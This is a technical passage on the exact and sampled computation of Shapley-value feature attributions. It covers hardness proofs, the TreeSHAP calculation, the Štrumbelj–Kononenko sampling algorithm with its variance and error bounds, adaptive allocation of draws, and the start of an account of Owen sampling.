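For (1 OR 1), the expected prediction is 3/4 at q = 0, 15/16 at q = 1/2 and 1 at q = 1. The equations give T₀ = 3/4, T₁ = 2 and T₂ = 1. T₁ is correct because two subsets have one known value, and the expected score for each is 1.

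The totals are enough because the Shapley value gives every subset of the same size the same weight. To find one feature's contribution, we compute the totals for the other features twice, once with this feature known and once with it unknown, and take the differences. The number of expected predictions needed for the whole procedure grows linearly with n, and solving the equations takes about n³ steps.

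So with independent features, the contributions are easy to compute for exactly those models whose average output is. These include linear regression, decision trees and sums of trees, but not logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers in use. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing logistic regression's expected prediction is #P-hard even under a uniform background distribution.

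They prove this by reduction from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals. Roughly, a logistic regression model with very large coefficients returns nearly 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and nearly 0 otherwise. Take four binary features with coefficients proportional to 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average prediction over the sixteen possible inputs is about 9/16 with the threshold just below 5, and about 7/16 with it just above 5. The difference shows that two of the inputs add up to exactly 5. These are 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two halves of the only equal split.

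How hard the contributions are to compute depends on their scale. Logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so the usual formula gives its contributions immediately on that scale, and only contributions to the *probability* are hard to compute. The same is true of naive Bayes. Computing the Titanic passenger's log-odds contributions took three logarithms, but Van den Broeck and colleagues list naive Bayes classifiers as #P-hard on the probability scale.

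These are worst-case results. Counting equal splits is hard only when the numbers can have many digits. If the coefficients are small whole numbers and the features are binary, we can add the features one at a time and tally how many inputs reach each total, which takes little computation. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that the difficulty of computing Shapley values for additive models depends on the type of input, the model's components, and whether the output is a number or a class.

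*NP-hard* problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Vidal and Ferry (2026) similarly note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that hardness rules out a polynomial-time method for all cases, assuming the usual conjectures, but that good solvers still handle many large cases in practice. A hardness proof for logistic regression therefore doesn't show that exact computation is infeasible for a particular model with 25 features.

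### Approximation within a relative factor

Some quantities that are hard to compute exactly are easy to approximate. One example is the number of inputs that satisfy a formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs, such as (A AND B) OR (C AND NOT D). Counting them exactly is #P-hard, but a randomised algorithm can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time.

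Arenas and colleagues prove that contributions have no such approximation for DNF formulas. For any error margin below 100%, no polynomial-time algorithm can return a number within that margin of the true contribution with a probability of at least 3/4, unless NP = RP. That equality would mean that randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The result holds even for independent binary features with a uniform background.

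The proof depends on contributions that are exactly zero. It adds a new feature z to a DNF formula F to make F OR z. If F is true for every input, z never changes the output, so its contribution is 0. If F is false for even one input, z = 1 has a positive contribution. An algorithm with a small percentage error must return exactly 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would determine whether F is always true. No known method can do that in polynomial time for every DNF formula.

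The positive contribution can be extremely small. If F has 20 features and is false only for the input that differs from the instance in all of them, the contribution of z is about 0.00000002. An algorithm that guarantees a small relative error has to distinguish this from zero, but a user who reads contributions in percentage points doesn't need to. The result is therefore compatible with sampling, which guarantees a small *absolute* error.

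Arenas and colleagues extend the result to formulas with no negations and at most two features in each AND. Such formulas are monotone, and checking whether they are always true is trivial, so the difficulty isn't confined to the trick with z. The researchers also prove that, under similar assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two features has the larger contribution. A user who wants only a ranking therefore can't avoid the problem completely. But the problem is limited to near-ties, because estimates with a small absolute error will put contributions that are far apart in the right order.

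### The effect of the replacement rule

Conditional replacement, which draws the missing values given the known ones, makes even a very simple model computationally hard to explain. Van den Broeck and colleagues consider a model that returns the value of one feature, like f = x₁ in the example with two identical features. They assume that the other features depend on x₁ but are independent of each other once x₁ is known, as in naive Bayes. Just deciding whether the contribution of x₁ exceeds a given number is then NP-hard.

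The coin-flipping argument fails here because revealing a feature also changes the distribution of the hidden ones, and each subset changes it differently. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing exact contributions is #P-hard even when the data set itself is used as the distribution. Each expected score is then an average over the rows that match the known values, which takes only one pass through the data, so the difficulty lies in combining the scores.

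Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare the two rules across several kinds of models:

| Model | Independent replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single decision trees, sums of trees | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the features are independent, otherwise hard |
| Tree ensembles that return a class | Hard | Hard |
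| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

"Otherwise" here means that the distribution is either the data set itself or a *hidden Markov model*, in which an unobserved state changes from one feature to the next and determines how likely each value is. Hidden Markov models can represent both independent features and any finite data set, so the polynomial-time results in the first row apply to a wide range of backgrounds. The results for neural networks cover networks with sigmoid units and a type of recurrent network, but not every combination of network, distribution and replacement rule. Some of these results hold even when all the missing values come from one fixed reference input, so that there is nothing to average over.

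This gives independent replacement a practical advantage for linear models and trees. Conditional replacement may still be right in principle, but anyone who chooses it should expect to rely on approximations.

### Why trees are easier

A decision tree sends each input down one path to one leaf, so the expected score is the sum of each leaf's score times the probability of reaching that leaf. By additivity, we can compute contributions for each leaf separately and add them up. Only features tested on the path to a leaf can have a nonzero contribution for that leaf.

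Take one leaf and assume that the features are independent. For each feature j on its path, let oⱼ be 1 if the instance's value satisfies the path's conditions on j, and 0 if it doesn't. Let pⱼ be the probability that a replacement value satisfies them. The probability of reaching the leaf is then a product with one factor per feature, oⱼ if the feature is known and pⱼ if it is hidden. To add up this product over all subsets of each size, we multiply out

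(p₁ + o₁t)(p₂ + o₂t)(p₃ + o₃t)…,

where t marks the known features. The number in front of tᵏ is the total for all subsets with k known features.

The rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) makes a small tree with two leaves where the score is 1. One requires the values (1, 0, 0) for the three features, and the other requires (1, 1, 1). Take the instance with A₁ = 0, A₂ = 0 and A₃ = 1, leaving out the irrelevant A₄, which the tree never tests. To find the contribution of A₁, we multiply the factors of A₂ and A₃:

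- Leaf (1, 0, 0): (1/2 + t)(1/2) = 1/4 + t/2
- Leaf (1, 1, 1): (1/2)(1/2 + t) = 1/4 + t/2

Together they give 1/2 + t, so the totals are 1/2 with neither feature known, 1 with one known and 0 with both. The Shapley weights for these sizes are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the weighted sum is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. Revealing A₁ changes its own factor from 1/2 to 0, so its contribution is −1/2 × 1/3 = −1/6, the same as from the full table of subsets.

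This saves work on longer paths. A path with D features has 2ᴰ subsets, but the multiplied-out product has only D + 1 terms, and multiplying in the features one at a time takes about D² steps. Dividing out one feature's factor then gives the totals for the others in about D steps, so finding the contributions of all D features takes about D² more steps.

A model with T trees, L leaves per tree and depth D therefore takes on the order of T × L × D² steps. This is the running time usually given for *TreeSHAP*, the tree algorithm Lundberg and colleagues developed for SHAP. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of 6, it comes to about 230,000 steps, and the total number of features hardly affects it.

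TreeSHAP is exact only for some definitions of removal. One version uses each branch's share of the training rows in place of the probabilities pⱼ, and this doesn't always match conditional replacement, as we saw with the two identical features. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that no correction could make it always match in polynomial time, assuming that #P-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time.

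Another version uses independent replacement with whole rows, and for that it is exact even if the features are correlated. It compares the instance with one background row at a time. For a given leaf, suppose that a features satisfy the path only with the instance's value and b features only with the row's value. If some feature satisfies the path with neither value, no subset reaches the leaf. Otherwise, a subset reaches it exactly when all of the a features are known and all of the b features are hidden. If the leaf's score is 1, each of the a features gets

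(a − 1)! b! / (a + b)!,

and each of the b features gets −a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)!. Averaging over the rows gives the contributions. No step requires the probability of one feature given another, so correlations don't make the calculation harder.

Sums of trees are easy to explain because each tree can be explained on its own and the results added. This stops working when the trees vote and the ensemble returns only the winning class, since the majority isn't a sum of the votes. Merging k voting trees with L leaves each into a single tree might need Lᵏ leaves, which is a million for three trees with 100 leaves each and infeasible for a forest of 100 such trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives evidence that the number of trees is a real obstacle by proving that the problem is hard in a technical sense that measures computation by the number of trees.

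Converting a sum of trees into a probability also removes the advantage. If every tree tests a single binary feature and a logistic function turns the total into a probability, the model is a logistic regression, and computing exact contributions to its probability is #P-hard. A user can get exact contributions quickly in log odds, but not in percentage points.

### Other models with a usable structure

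Arenas and colleagues extend the argument for trees to a larger class of models, *deterministic and decomposable* circuits. A circuit combines binary features through AND, OR and NOT gates. It is decomposable if no two inputs to an AND gate depend on the same feature, and deterministic if no two inputs to an OR gate can be true together. The rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) is such a circuit if we write A₂ = A₃ as "both are 1 or both are 0".

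The algorithm starts from the individual features and computes the totals for each subset size at every gate. At an OR gate it adds the totals of the inputs, after adjusting them if the inputs depend on different features. At an AND gate it multiplies them as in the tree calculation, which is valid because the inputs share no features. Computing one contribution takes time proportional to the size of the circuit times n², counting each arithmetic operation as one step.

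Decision trees are a special case of these circuits, some of which are exponentially smaller than any equivalent tree. Arenas and colleagues also prove that the problem becomes #P-hard if either condition is dropped. The algorithm assumes that features are independent, but they can have more than two values.

Exact methods also exist for several other structured models. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists Gaussian processes, networks built from products of kernels, and graph neural networks among them. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends the theory to more expressive models and distributions, and analyses how much parallel computation can speed up the calculation. For neural networks in general, *Verified SHAP* (2026) derives provable bounds on the exact values under independent replacement.

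## The sampling algorithm and its error

Most classifiers lack the structure that fast exact methods need, and someone who can only send inputs to a model couldn't use that structure anyway. But a contribution is an average, so we can estimate it from a random sample. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed an algorithm for this in 2010, which later papers call IME.

### One draw, step by step

The algorithm estimates the contribution of one feature, i, to the class score of the instance x. We choose a number of draws, m, and repeat the following steps m times:

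1. Pick a random ordering O of the features, with every ordering equally likely.
2. Pick a random input y from the background distribution, which in 2010 was uniform over all possible inputs.
3. Build a first input with x's values for feature i and all the features before it in O, and y's values for the rest.
4. Build a second input that is the same except that feature i also has its value from y.
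5. Run the classifier on both inputs and subtract the second score from the first.

The average of the m differences is the estimate.

In the earlier example, with the rule C = A₁ AND (A₂ = A₃) and the instance (0, 0, 1, 0), the exact contribution of A₁ is −1/6. Suppose we draw the ordering A₃, A₁, A₄, A₂ and the input y = (1, 1, 0, 1). Only A₃ comes before A₁, so the first input has A₃ and A₁ from the instance and the rest from y, which gives (0, 1, 1, 1). The second has only A₃ from the instance, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The rule is false for the first and true for the second, so the difference is 0 − 1 = −1.

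For this feature, every draw is either −1 or 0, because the first input always has A₁ = 0 and so scores 0. About one draw in six is −1, so the average approaches −1/6. For the irrelevant feature A₄, every draw is 0, so a single draw gives the exact contribution.

The order of the features that come before i doesn't affect either input. Drawing an ordering is therefore just a way to draw a subset with the right probability, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out. We could instead pick a size k at random from 0 to n − 1 and then pick k of the other features at random.

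### Why one draw covers both sums

Sampling orderings avoids going through every subset and every combination of hidden values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko saw that one background input is enough for each ordering, so there is no need to run the classifier on many background inputs to get Δ accurately before and after revealing feature i.

They put the definition of Δ into the formula that averages over orderings. The average score with no feature known appears in both Δ terms and cancels, which leaves

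φᵢ = (1 / (n! · |A|)) · the sum over all orderings O and all inputs y of [ f(first input) − f(second input) ],

where |A| is the number of possible inputs. Here y runs over complete inputs, although the instance's values overwrite some of its entries. This counts every mixed input several times, but equally often for a given subset, so the average doesn't change. It also means that we can draw y without looking at O.

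The double sum is now a single average over pairs (O, y), and each draw picks one of these pairs with equal probability, so the expected value of a draw is exactly φᵢ. The average of m draws is therefore an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that if we repeated the whole procedure many times, the results would average out to the true contribution. This is true for any m, including m = 1, although one draw is usually a very poor estimate.

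Using the same y in both inputs also reduces the noise. For the linear model f = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4 at (1/2, 1/3), with both features uniform on [−1, 1], a draw for x₁ is always 2(1/2 − y₁), because the x₂ terms cancel. The *variance* of a draw, its average squared distance from its mean, is 4/3. If we drew a separate y for each input, the x₂ terms would no longer cancel when x₂ is hidden, and the variance would rise to 13/3. We would need more than three times as many draws for the same accuracy.

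Sharing y between the two inputs relies on independent replacement, and it works with any of the usual backgrounds, including whole rows. Conditional replacement generally needs a separate distribution for each input, because the two inputs have different known features. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) still uses the 2010 loop to explain predictions about text when it fills in random values, and describes a separate version for conditional values.

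### How many draws does (1 OR 1) need?

For (1 OR 1) we can list every possible draw. There are two orderings and four background inputs, which makes eight equally likely pairs. For the first value, the draws are:

| Ordering | y | First input | Second input | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| x₁, x₂ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
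| x₁, x₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| x₂, x₁ | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x₂, x₁ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| x₂, x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| x₂, x₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

A draw is 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1/8, the exact contribution. Its variance is 1/8 × 7/8 = 7/64, or about 0.11.

The average of m independent draws has variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of one draw. By the central limit theorem, the average is also approximately normally distributed when m is large. A normal variable falls within 2.576 standard deviations of its mean 99% of the time. To be 99% confident that the absolute error is below e, we therefore need 2.576 × σ/√m to be at most e, or

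m = 2.576² σ² / e².

For (1 OR 1) and an error of 0.01 (one percentage point), this gives 6.635 × 0.1094 / 0.0001, or about 7,300 draws. That is far too many for a function with four possible inputs, but a feature with this variance would need the same number in a model with a hundred features.

For the same number of model calls, drawing a new ordering each time also gives a smaller variance than reusing one ordering with several background inputs. Of the 7/64, 1/64 comes from differences between the orderings (the average draw is 1/4 if x₁ comes first and 0 if it comes second), and 6/64 comes from the choice of y. If we used 100 background inputs for every ordering and kept the total number of model calls the same, the choice of y would contribute as much to the variance of the estimate as before, but the orderings would contribute 100 times as much, because we would have only a hundredth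 as many. The variance of the estimate would be (100 + 6)/7, or about 15, times as large.

### The worst case

We usually don't know σ² in advance. But a class score lies between 0 and 1, so a draw lies between −1 and 1, and its variance is at most 1, which it reaches only if half of the draws are 1 and the other half −1. With σ² = 1, the formula gives about 66,000 draws per feature for an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence (Štrumbelj and Kononenko give about 65,000).

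For a binary feature with a uniform background, the variance is at most 1/2. The background input has the same value as the instance half the time, which makes the two inputs identical, so at least half the draws are 0. The number of draws needed is then at most about 33,000. With k equally likely values, the variance is at most 1 − 1/k.

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is exact only in the limit of infinitely many draws. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, object to error bounds of this kind for Shapley values, because with a finite sample and an unknown distribution, nobody can say how far off the approximation is. They replace it with two inequalities that hold for any number of draws. If δ is the permitted chance of failure and r is the range of the draws (the largest possible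 minus the smallest), then

- Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range, gives m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2e²), and
- Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the variance, gives m = σ² / (δe²).

With e = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the three rules give:

| | Normal approximation | Hoeffding | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 OR 1), variance 7/64, range 1 | 7,257 | 26,492 | 109,375 |
| Worst case, variance 1, range 2 | 66,349 | 105,967 | 1,000,000 |

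We know that the range in the first row is 1 only because a 1 can never make an OR false. For an unknown classifier, we would have to use a range of 2.

In the worst case, a firm guarantee requires about 60% more draws than the approximate rule, which is a modest increase. The objection matters less here than in games where a player's effect can be arbitrarily large, because every draw lies between −1 and 1, so rare but enormous values can't occur. A more serious practical risk is that σ² has to be estimated from a sample. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this risk because it doesn't use σ².

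### What "polynomial time" promises

None of these formulas contains n, so for a fixed error and confidence level, the upper limit on the number of draws per feature is the same for 5 features as for 500. An explanation covers n features, and each draw takes two model calls, so the total time is proportional to n times the time for one call. In its comparison of sampling methods, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) likewise increases the total number of samples linearly with the number of features.

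The guarantee applies to each feature separately. At 99% confidence, we should expect about one estimate in a hundred to miss its target, and an explanation with 100 features will probably contain such a miss. To cover all the features at once, one can divide the permitted chance of failure among them. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide what context to discard, has a bound of this type. With draws between −1 and 1, it requires

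m = 2 ln(2n/δ) / e².

At an error of 0.01 and 99% confidence, this is about 106,000 draws for one feature, 152,000 for ten and 198,000 for a hundred. Each tenfold increase in the number of features adds about 46,000 draws. Limiting the combined error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) instead requires many more draws. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) gives a bound for that case in which the number of sampled orderings grows like n log n.

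The number of draws m is also proportional to 1/e², so each further decimal place takes 100 times as many draws. An error of 0.001 requires up to 6.6 million draws per feature, which makes sampling practical for two correct decimals but infeasible for ten.

The error is also absolute. In the worked example at (0, 0, 1, 0), the contribution of A₁ is −1/6 and that of A₂ is −1/24, but the variances of their draws are nearly the same (0.139 and 0.123). A₂'s variance is high relative to its contribution because some of its draws are +1 and others −1. Each feature needs between 8,000 and 9,300 draws for an error of 0.01, which is 6% of A₁'s contribution but 24% of A₂'s. Estimating A₂'s contribution to within 6% would take 16 times as many draws.

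*Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) handles percentage errors by replacing e with e · φᵢ in Hoeffding's formula. Since φᵢ is the unknown being estimated, a known positive lower bound on its size can be used instead, though this requires some extra draws. If the contribution might be zero, no such bound exists, which is consistent with the hardness results for relative errors.

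With many features, even an absolute error of 0.01 may be too coarse. If 279 contributions are all positive, they average at most 1/279, or about 0.004, because they can't add up to more than 1. The algorithm could return 0 for nearly all of them and still be within the allowed error. That wouldn't matter to a user who only wants to find the few large contributions, but the order of the small ones would be mostly noise.

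### Walking through a whole ordering

Štrumbelj and Kononenko started from an algorithm by Castro, Gómez and Tejada, published in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009). Mann and Shapley had already sampled orderings in 1960 to study voting in the American electoral college, according to *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) credits Castro and colleagues with the first version for cooperative games in general.

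Castro and colleagues take the earnings of each subset as given, so they only need to sample orderings. Their algorithm uses each ordering for all the players, recording what each one adds on joining. For a classifier, we can do the same by starting from a background input and replacing its values with the instance's one at a time. With the ordering and background input from before, the walk looks like this:

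| Step | Input | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background input | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | |
| Reveal A₃ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | A₃: +1 |
| Reveal A₁ | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | A₁: −1 |
| Reveal A₄ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | A₄: 0 |
| Reveal A₂ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | A₂: 0 |

These five model calls give one draw for each of the four features. The 2010 algorithm would need eight, because it evaluates two inputs for every feature. For n features, a walk takes n + 1 calls instead of 2n, which is just over half as many when n is large.

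A walk also preserves efficiency. The changes add up to f(x) − f(y) because the intermediate scores cancel. After m walks, the estimated contributions add up exactly to the prediction minus the average score of the background inputs we drew. This equals Δ(N) if the drawn inputs have the same average score as the whole background, as they do when we use every row of a small background data set equally often. If we estimate each feature's contribution from separate draws, the estimates have separate errors, so their sum usually differs slightly from Δ(N).

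When features share an ordering, their errors depend on each other, but each feature still gets m independent draws. The error bound for each feature is therefore the same as before, as Maleki and colleagues note. For (1 OR 1), both values still have variance 7/64, but they can't both get a 1 from the same walk, so their errors tend to offset each other. The variance of their sum is 12/64, compared with 14/64 if we sample them separately.

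The 2010 algorithm treats the features one by one, even though the walk seems better in every way. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) notes that IME has to average over a large enough sample for each feature separately. This lets the algorithm use more draws for some features than for others, which is impossible if every walk covers all of them.

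### The experiments of 2010

Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested their algorithm on 23 data sets with eight kinds of classifier: decision trees, naive Bayes, a support vector machine, a neural network, random forests, logistic regression, and two boosted models, one combining many naive Bayes classifiers and the other many trees. They ran everything on a laptop with a 2 GHz processor, so the timings are mainly of historical interest, but the variances are still informative because they don't depend on the hardware.

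The first experiment used half of each data set for training and the other half as instances to explain. It compared the estimates with exact contributions on the small artificial data sets. About 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000, the estimates for every feature and test instance were very close to the exact values. This agrees with the formula, by which a feature with variance 0.25 should have an error below 0.041 in 99% of cases with 1,000 draws, and below 0.013 with 10,000.

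The number of draws needed depends on how much a model's score changes with its inputs, whether or not the model is accurate. Models that had learned little needed few draws, because every draw is close to zero when the score hardly changes. For example, naive Bayes needed few draws on a data set where it was 32% accurate and always guessing the most common class would have been 33% accurate. It needed many more on a data set where it was 92% accurate. The neural network that had memorised random noise also needed many more.

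The second experiment used 50,000 samples per feature to measure the variances. The highest variance for any feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.44 across the data sets, well below the theoretical limit of 1. With a variance of 0.44, an error of 0.01 takes about 29,000 samples. Outside the paper's own artificial data sets, the variance was never above 0.31, which takes about 21,000 samples for the same error.

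The value of 0.44 comes from an artificial problem in which the class is the colour of a point on a four-by-four chessboard, and we can check it by hand. Replacing the column changes the colour half the time, so half of the draws are +1 or −1. The exact contribution is 1/4 for both the row and the column. The variance is therefore 1/2 − 1/16 = 7/16, or 0.4375. This rounds to 0.44, so at least one of the classifiers must have learned the chessboard almost perfectly.

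If each feature gets only as many draws as it needs, the sum of the variances over all features determines how many draws the whole explanation needs. This sum was highest, at 1.62, for a problem with six features, in which the class is 1 if exactly two of them have the value 1. It was 0.76 for a data set with 38 features and 0.28 for one with 279.

The sum of the variances doesn't have to grow with n. In a linear model, a draw for feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ), which has variance βᵢ² Var(Xᵢ). If the features are independent, these variances add up to the variance of the model's output. When that output is a score between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, however many features there are. Interactions can make the sum larger. For xor with n relevant binary features, the draws for each feature have a variance of about 1/2, so the sum is about n/2.

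For small data sets, the laptop produced an explanation with an error of 0.01 almost instantly. For larger data sets, most explanations took less than a minute. Some boosted naive Bayes models and one neural network took longer because they were slow to classify a single input.

The method was too slow for the data set on irregular heartbeats, which has 279 features. Explaining one prediction of the boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features. They add, reasonably, that an explanation with a hundred numbers would be hard to understand anyway.

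But judging by the variances, much of this work could be avoided. The most variable feature in that data set has a variance of about 0.03 and so needs about 2,000 draws. Using that many for all 279 features would take over 550,000 draws. Setting each feature's number of draws in proportion to its variance would take only about 19,000 in total, since the variances add up to at most about 0.28. Štrumbelj and Kononenko left this improvement to later work and presented it in 2013, along with a second improvement.

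### Quasi-random draws

Random points tend to cluster and leave gaps. A *quasi-random* sequence is a fixed list of points that are spread more evenly, and often gives a more accurate average from the same number of points. Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced ordinary random numbers with the Sobol sequence, a standard choice in numerical integration.

In theory, Sobol points can have a large advantage over random samples when m is huge and d, the number of random numbers each draw requires, is small. The error of a random sample shrinks like 1/√m, while the unevenness of Sobol points shrinks like (log m)ᵈ/m. But each draw has to specify an ordering and a value for every feature, so d grows with n. With d = 10 and m = 10,000, (log m)ᵈ/m is still above 400,000, which is too large to guarantee any useful accuracy. Any benefit at that size must come from models that depend mostly on a few of the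 numbers.

This may explain why the measured improvement was small. Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared four versions of the algorithm, with and without each of the two additions, on every suitable pairing of their data sets and models. They trained each model on 500 resampled versions of the data and measured the average squared error for different numbers of draws. Both additions reduced the error, and using them together reduced it most, but quasi-random draws helped much less than adaptive ones.

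Mitchell and colleagues later used Sobol points differently, converting them into evenly spread orderings. They explained models of 100 decision trees on six data sets, with a fixed background of 100 rows so that they could compare the estimates with exact values. On four of the six, the Sobol orderings did worse than the much simpler method of pairing each random ordering with its reverse.

### Adaptive allocation

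Suppose we have M draws in total and give mᵢ of them to feature i. The best way to divide the draws depends on which error we want to keep small.

The expected squared error for feature i is σᵢ²/mᵢ. One more draw for that feature reduces it by about σᵢ²/mᵢ². If this reduction were larger for one feature than for another, we could lower the total error by moving a draw from the second to the first. The reductions are therefore equal at the best allocation, so mᵢ is proportional to σᵢ. Jerzy Neyman proposed this rule in 1934 for dividing a survey sample among parts of a population.

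The average distance of a normal variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected absolute error is about 0.80 σᵢ/√mᵢ. One more draw reduces this error by an amount proportional to σᵢ/mᵢ^(3/2). Setting these reductions equal for all i makes mᵢ proportional to σᵢ^(2/3).

The third aim in the 2010 paper was to give every feature the same guarantee. This requires σᵢ²/mᵢ to be equal for all features, so mᵢ is proportional to σᵢ².

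Here is how each rule divides 10,000 draws when one feature has a standard deviation of 0.4 and nine others have 0.05:

| Aim | mᵢ proportional to | Draws for the first feature | Draws for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of draws | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lowest total absolute error | σᵢ^(2/3) | 3,077 | 769 |
| Lowest total squared error | σᵢ | 4,706 | 588 |
| Same error for every feature | σᵢ² | 8,767 | 137 |

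If we divided the draws equally, we would need about 25,000 to match the total squared error in the third row, which used 10,000. Matching the total absolute error in the second row would take only about 13,000.

In practice, we have to estimate the standard deviations as we sample. The 2013 algorithm first takes a minimum number of draws for every feature and estimates each variance from them. It then takes the remaining draws one at a time, always for the feature where the next draw should reduce the expected error most, and updates that feature's variance after each draw. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show that choosing one step at a time is optimal for given variances. They argue from the fact that the error falls with every draw, but the proof needs each further draw for a feature to reduce the error less than the one before, which is also true here.

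The algorithm can go wrong when its first estimate of a feature's variance is too low. Suppose that a feature's draws are 1 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise, so that its contribution is 0.02. The chance that the first 30 draws are all 0 is 55%. The estimated variance is then 0, so the calculated benefit of further draws is also 0. The feature gets no more draws while any other feature has a positive estimated variance, and its estimated contribution stays at 0. In the other 45% of runs, the feature gets more draws, and its estimate ends up near 0.02 if there are many of them. The average over all runs is then only about 0.009, so the adaptive version is no longer unbiased.

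The absolute error in this example is small, but a user who sees a contribution of exactly 0 might conclude that the model ignores the feature. Raising the minimum number of initial draws to 200 reduces the chance of seeing only zeros to 2%. *Explainable AI for Trees* treats this minimum as a setting to tune when it runs IME.

Walking through whole orderings uses fewer model calls per draw than adaptive sampling. Suppose that k of the n features have draws with equal variance σ², and the draws for all the others are always 0. With C model calls, the walks give each feature C/(n + 1) draws, and the total squared error is kσ²(n + 1)/C. Adaptive sampling has C/2 draws to divide among the k features that need them, so its total squared error is 2k²σ²/C, if we ignore the initial draws. Adaptive sampling therefore has the smaller error when k < (n + 1)/2, which is roughly when fewer than half of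 the features matter. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* finds that adaptive sampling can greatly speed up convergence when many features have little importance.

To test how the adaptive version scales, Štrumbelj and Kononenko gradually added features to two artificial data sets, until one had 40 and the other had 50. They required a relative error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For (1 OR 1), this would take about 269,000 draws per value, compared with about 4,200 for an absolute error of 0.01 at the same confidence. They report that their computer could still explain a prediction in real time with a few dozen features, whichever model they used. The differences between models came mostly from the time needed for a single prediction, which adaptive sampling can't reduce because it only lowers the number of predictions.

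## Estimators that need fewer model calls

Even when we reveal every feature in an ordering, one at a time, we use each score in the estimates of at most two features, the one revealed just before it and the one revealed just after. Later estimators are more accurate for the same number of model calls because they choose the subsets more evenly or use each score in the estimate of every feature.

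Most of these methods assume that Δ(S) is available for any subset S, and they measure computation in *subset evaluations*. Each evaluation takes one model call per background input, so 1,000 evaluations can mean 1,000 model calls in an experiment with one background input and 50,000 in an experiment with 50.

### Covering every subset size

The contribution of feature i is the average of m₀, …, mₙ₋₁, where mₖ is the average effect of revealing feature i when k other features are known. Random orderings choose k at random, so some values of k get more draws than others. *Stratified sampling* fixes the number of draws for each k in advance, estimates each mₖ separately and averages the estimates. This removes the part of the variance that comes from differences between the mₖ.

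For the first value in (1 OR 1), a draw is 1 with probability 1/4 if the value comes first in the ordering, which gives a variance of 3/16, and is always 0 if the value comes second. The average of two independent draws with random orderings has variance 7/128. Taking one draw from each position lowers the variance by one seventh, to (3/16 + 0)/4 = 3/64. Taking both draws from the first position would lower it to 3/128, since draws from the second are always 0, but in practice one needs a trial run to find out which positions vary. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017) combined stratification by a feature's position in the ordering with an optimal allocation of this kind.

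*Paired sampling* of orderings uses each random ordering together with its reverse. With two features, this is the same as stratifying, so the variance is again 3/64. With more features, pairing has an additional advantage, because the features that come before i in one ordering come after it in the other. Suppose that Δ has no interactions among more than two features. Revealing i when the features in S are known then changes Δ by

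I({i}) + the sum of I({i, j}) over all j in S.

In the reverse ordering, the sum runs over the features that were missing from S, so the average of the two changes is I({i}) plus half of every pairwise interaction that includes i, which is exactly φᵢ. If we can compute Δ exactly, one pair of orderings gives the exact contributions of all the features. For (1 OR 1), the two changes are 1/4 and 0, and their average is 1/8. The variance of 3/64 comes entirely from using one random background input instead of averaging over all of them.

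### Owen sampling and its bias

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found another way to cover the sizes evenly in 1972. Suppose that each feature other than i is known with probability q, independently of the rest, and let eᵢ(q) be the average effect of revealing i. Then

φᵢ = the integral of eᵢ(q) from q = 0 to q = 1,

because letting q range evenly from 0 to 1 makes every subset size equally likely. Okhrati and Lipani built an algorithm on this formula, which they called Owen sampling, in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020). It takes evenly spaced values of q, draws a few random subsets at each, and averages all the effects.

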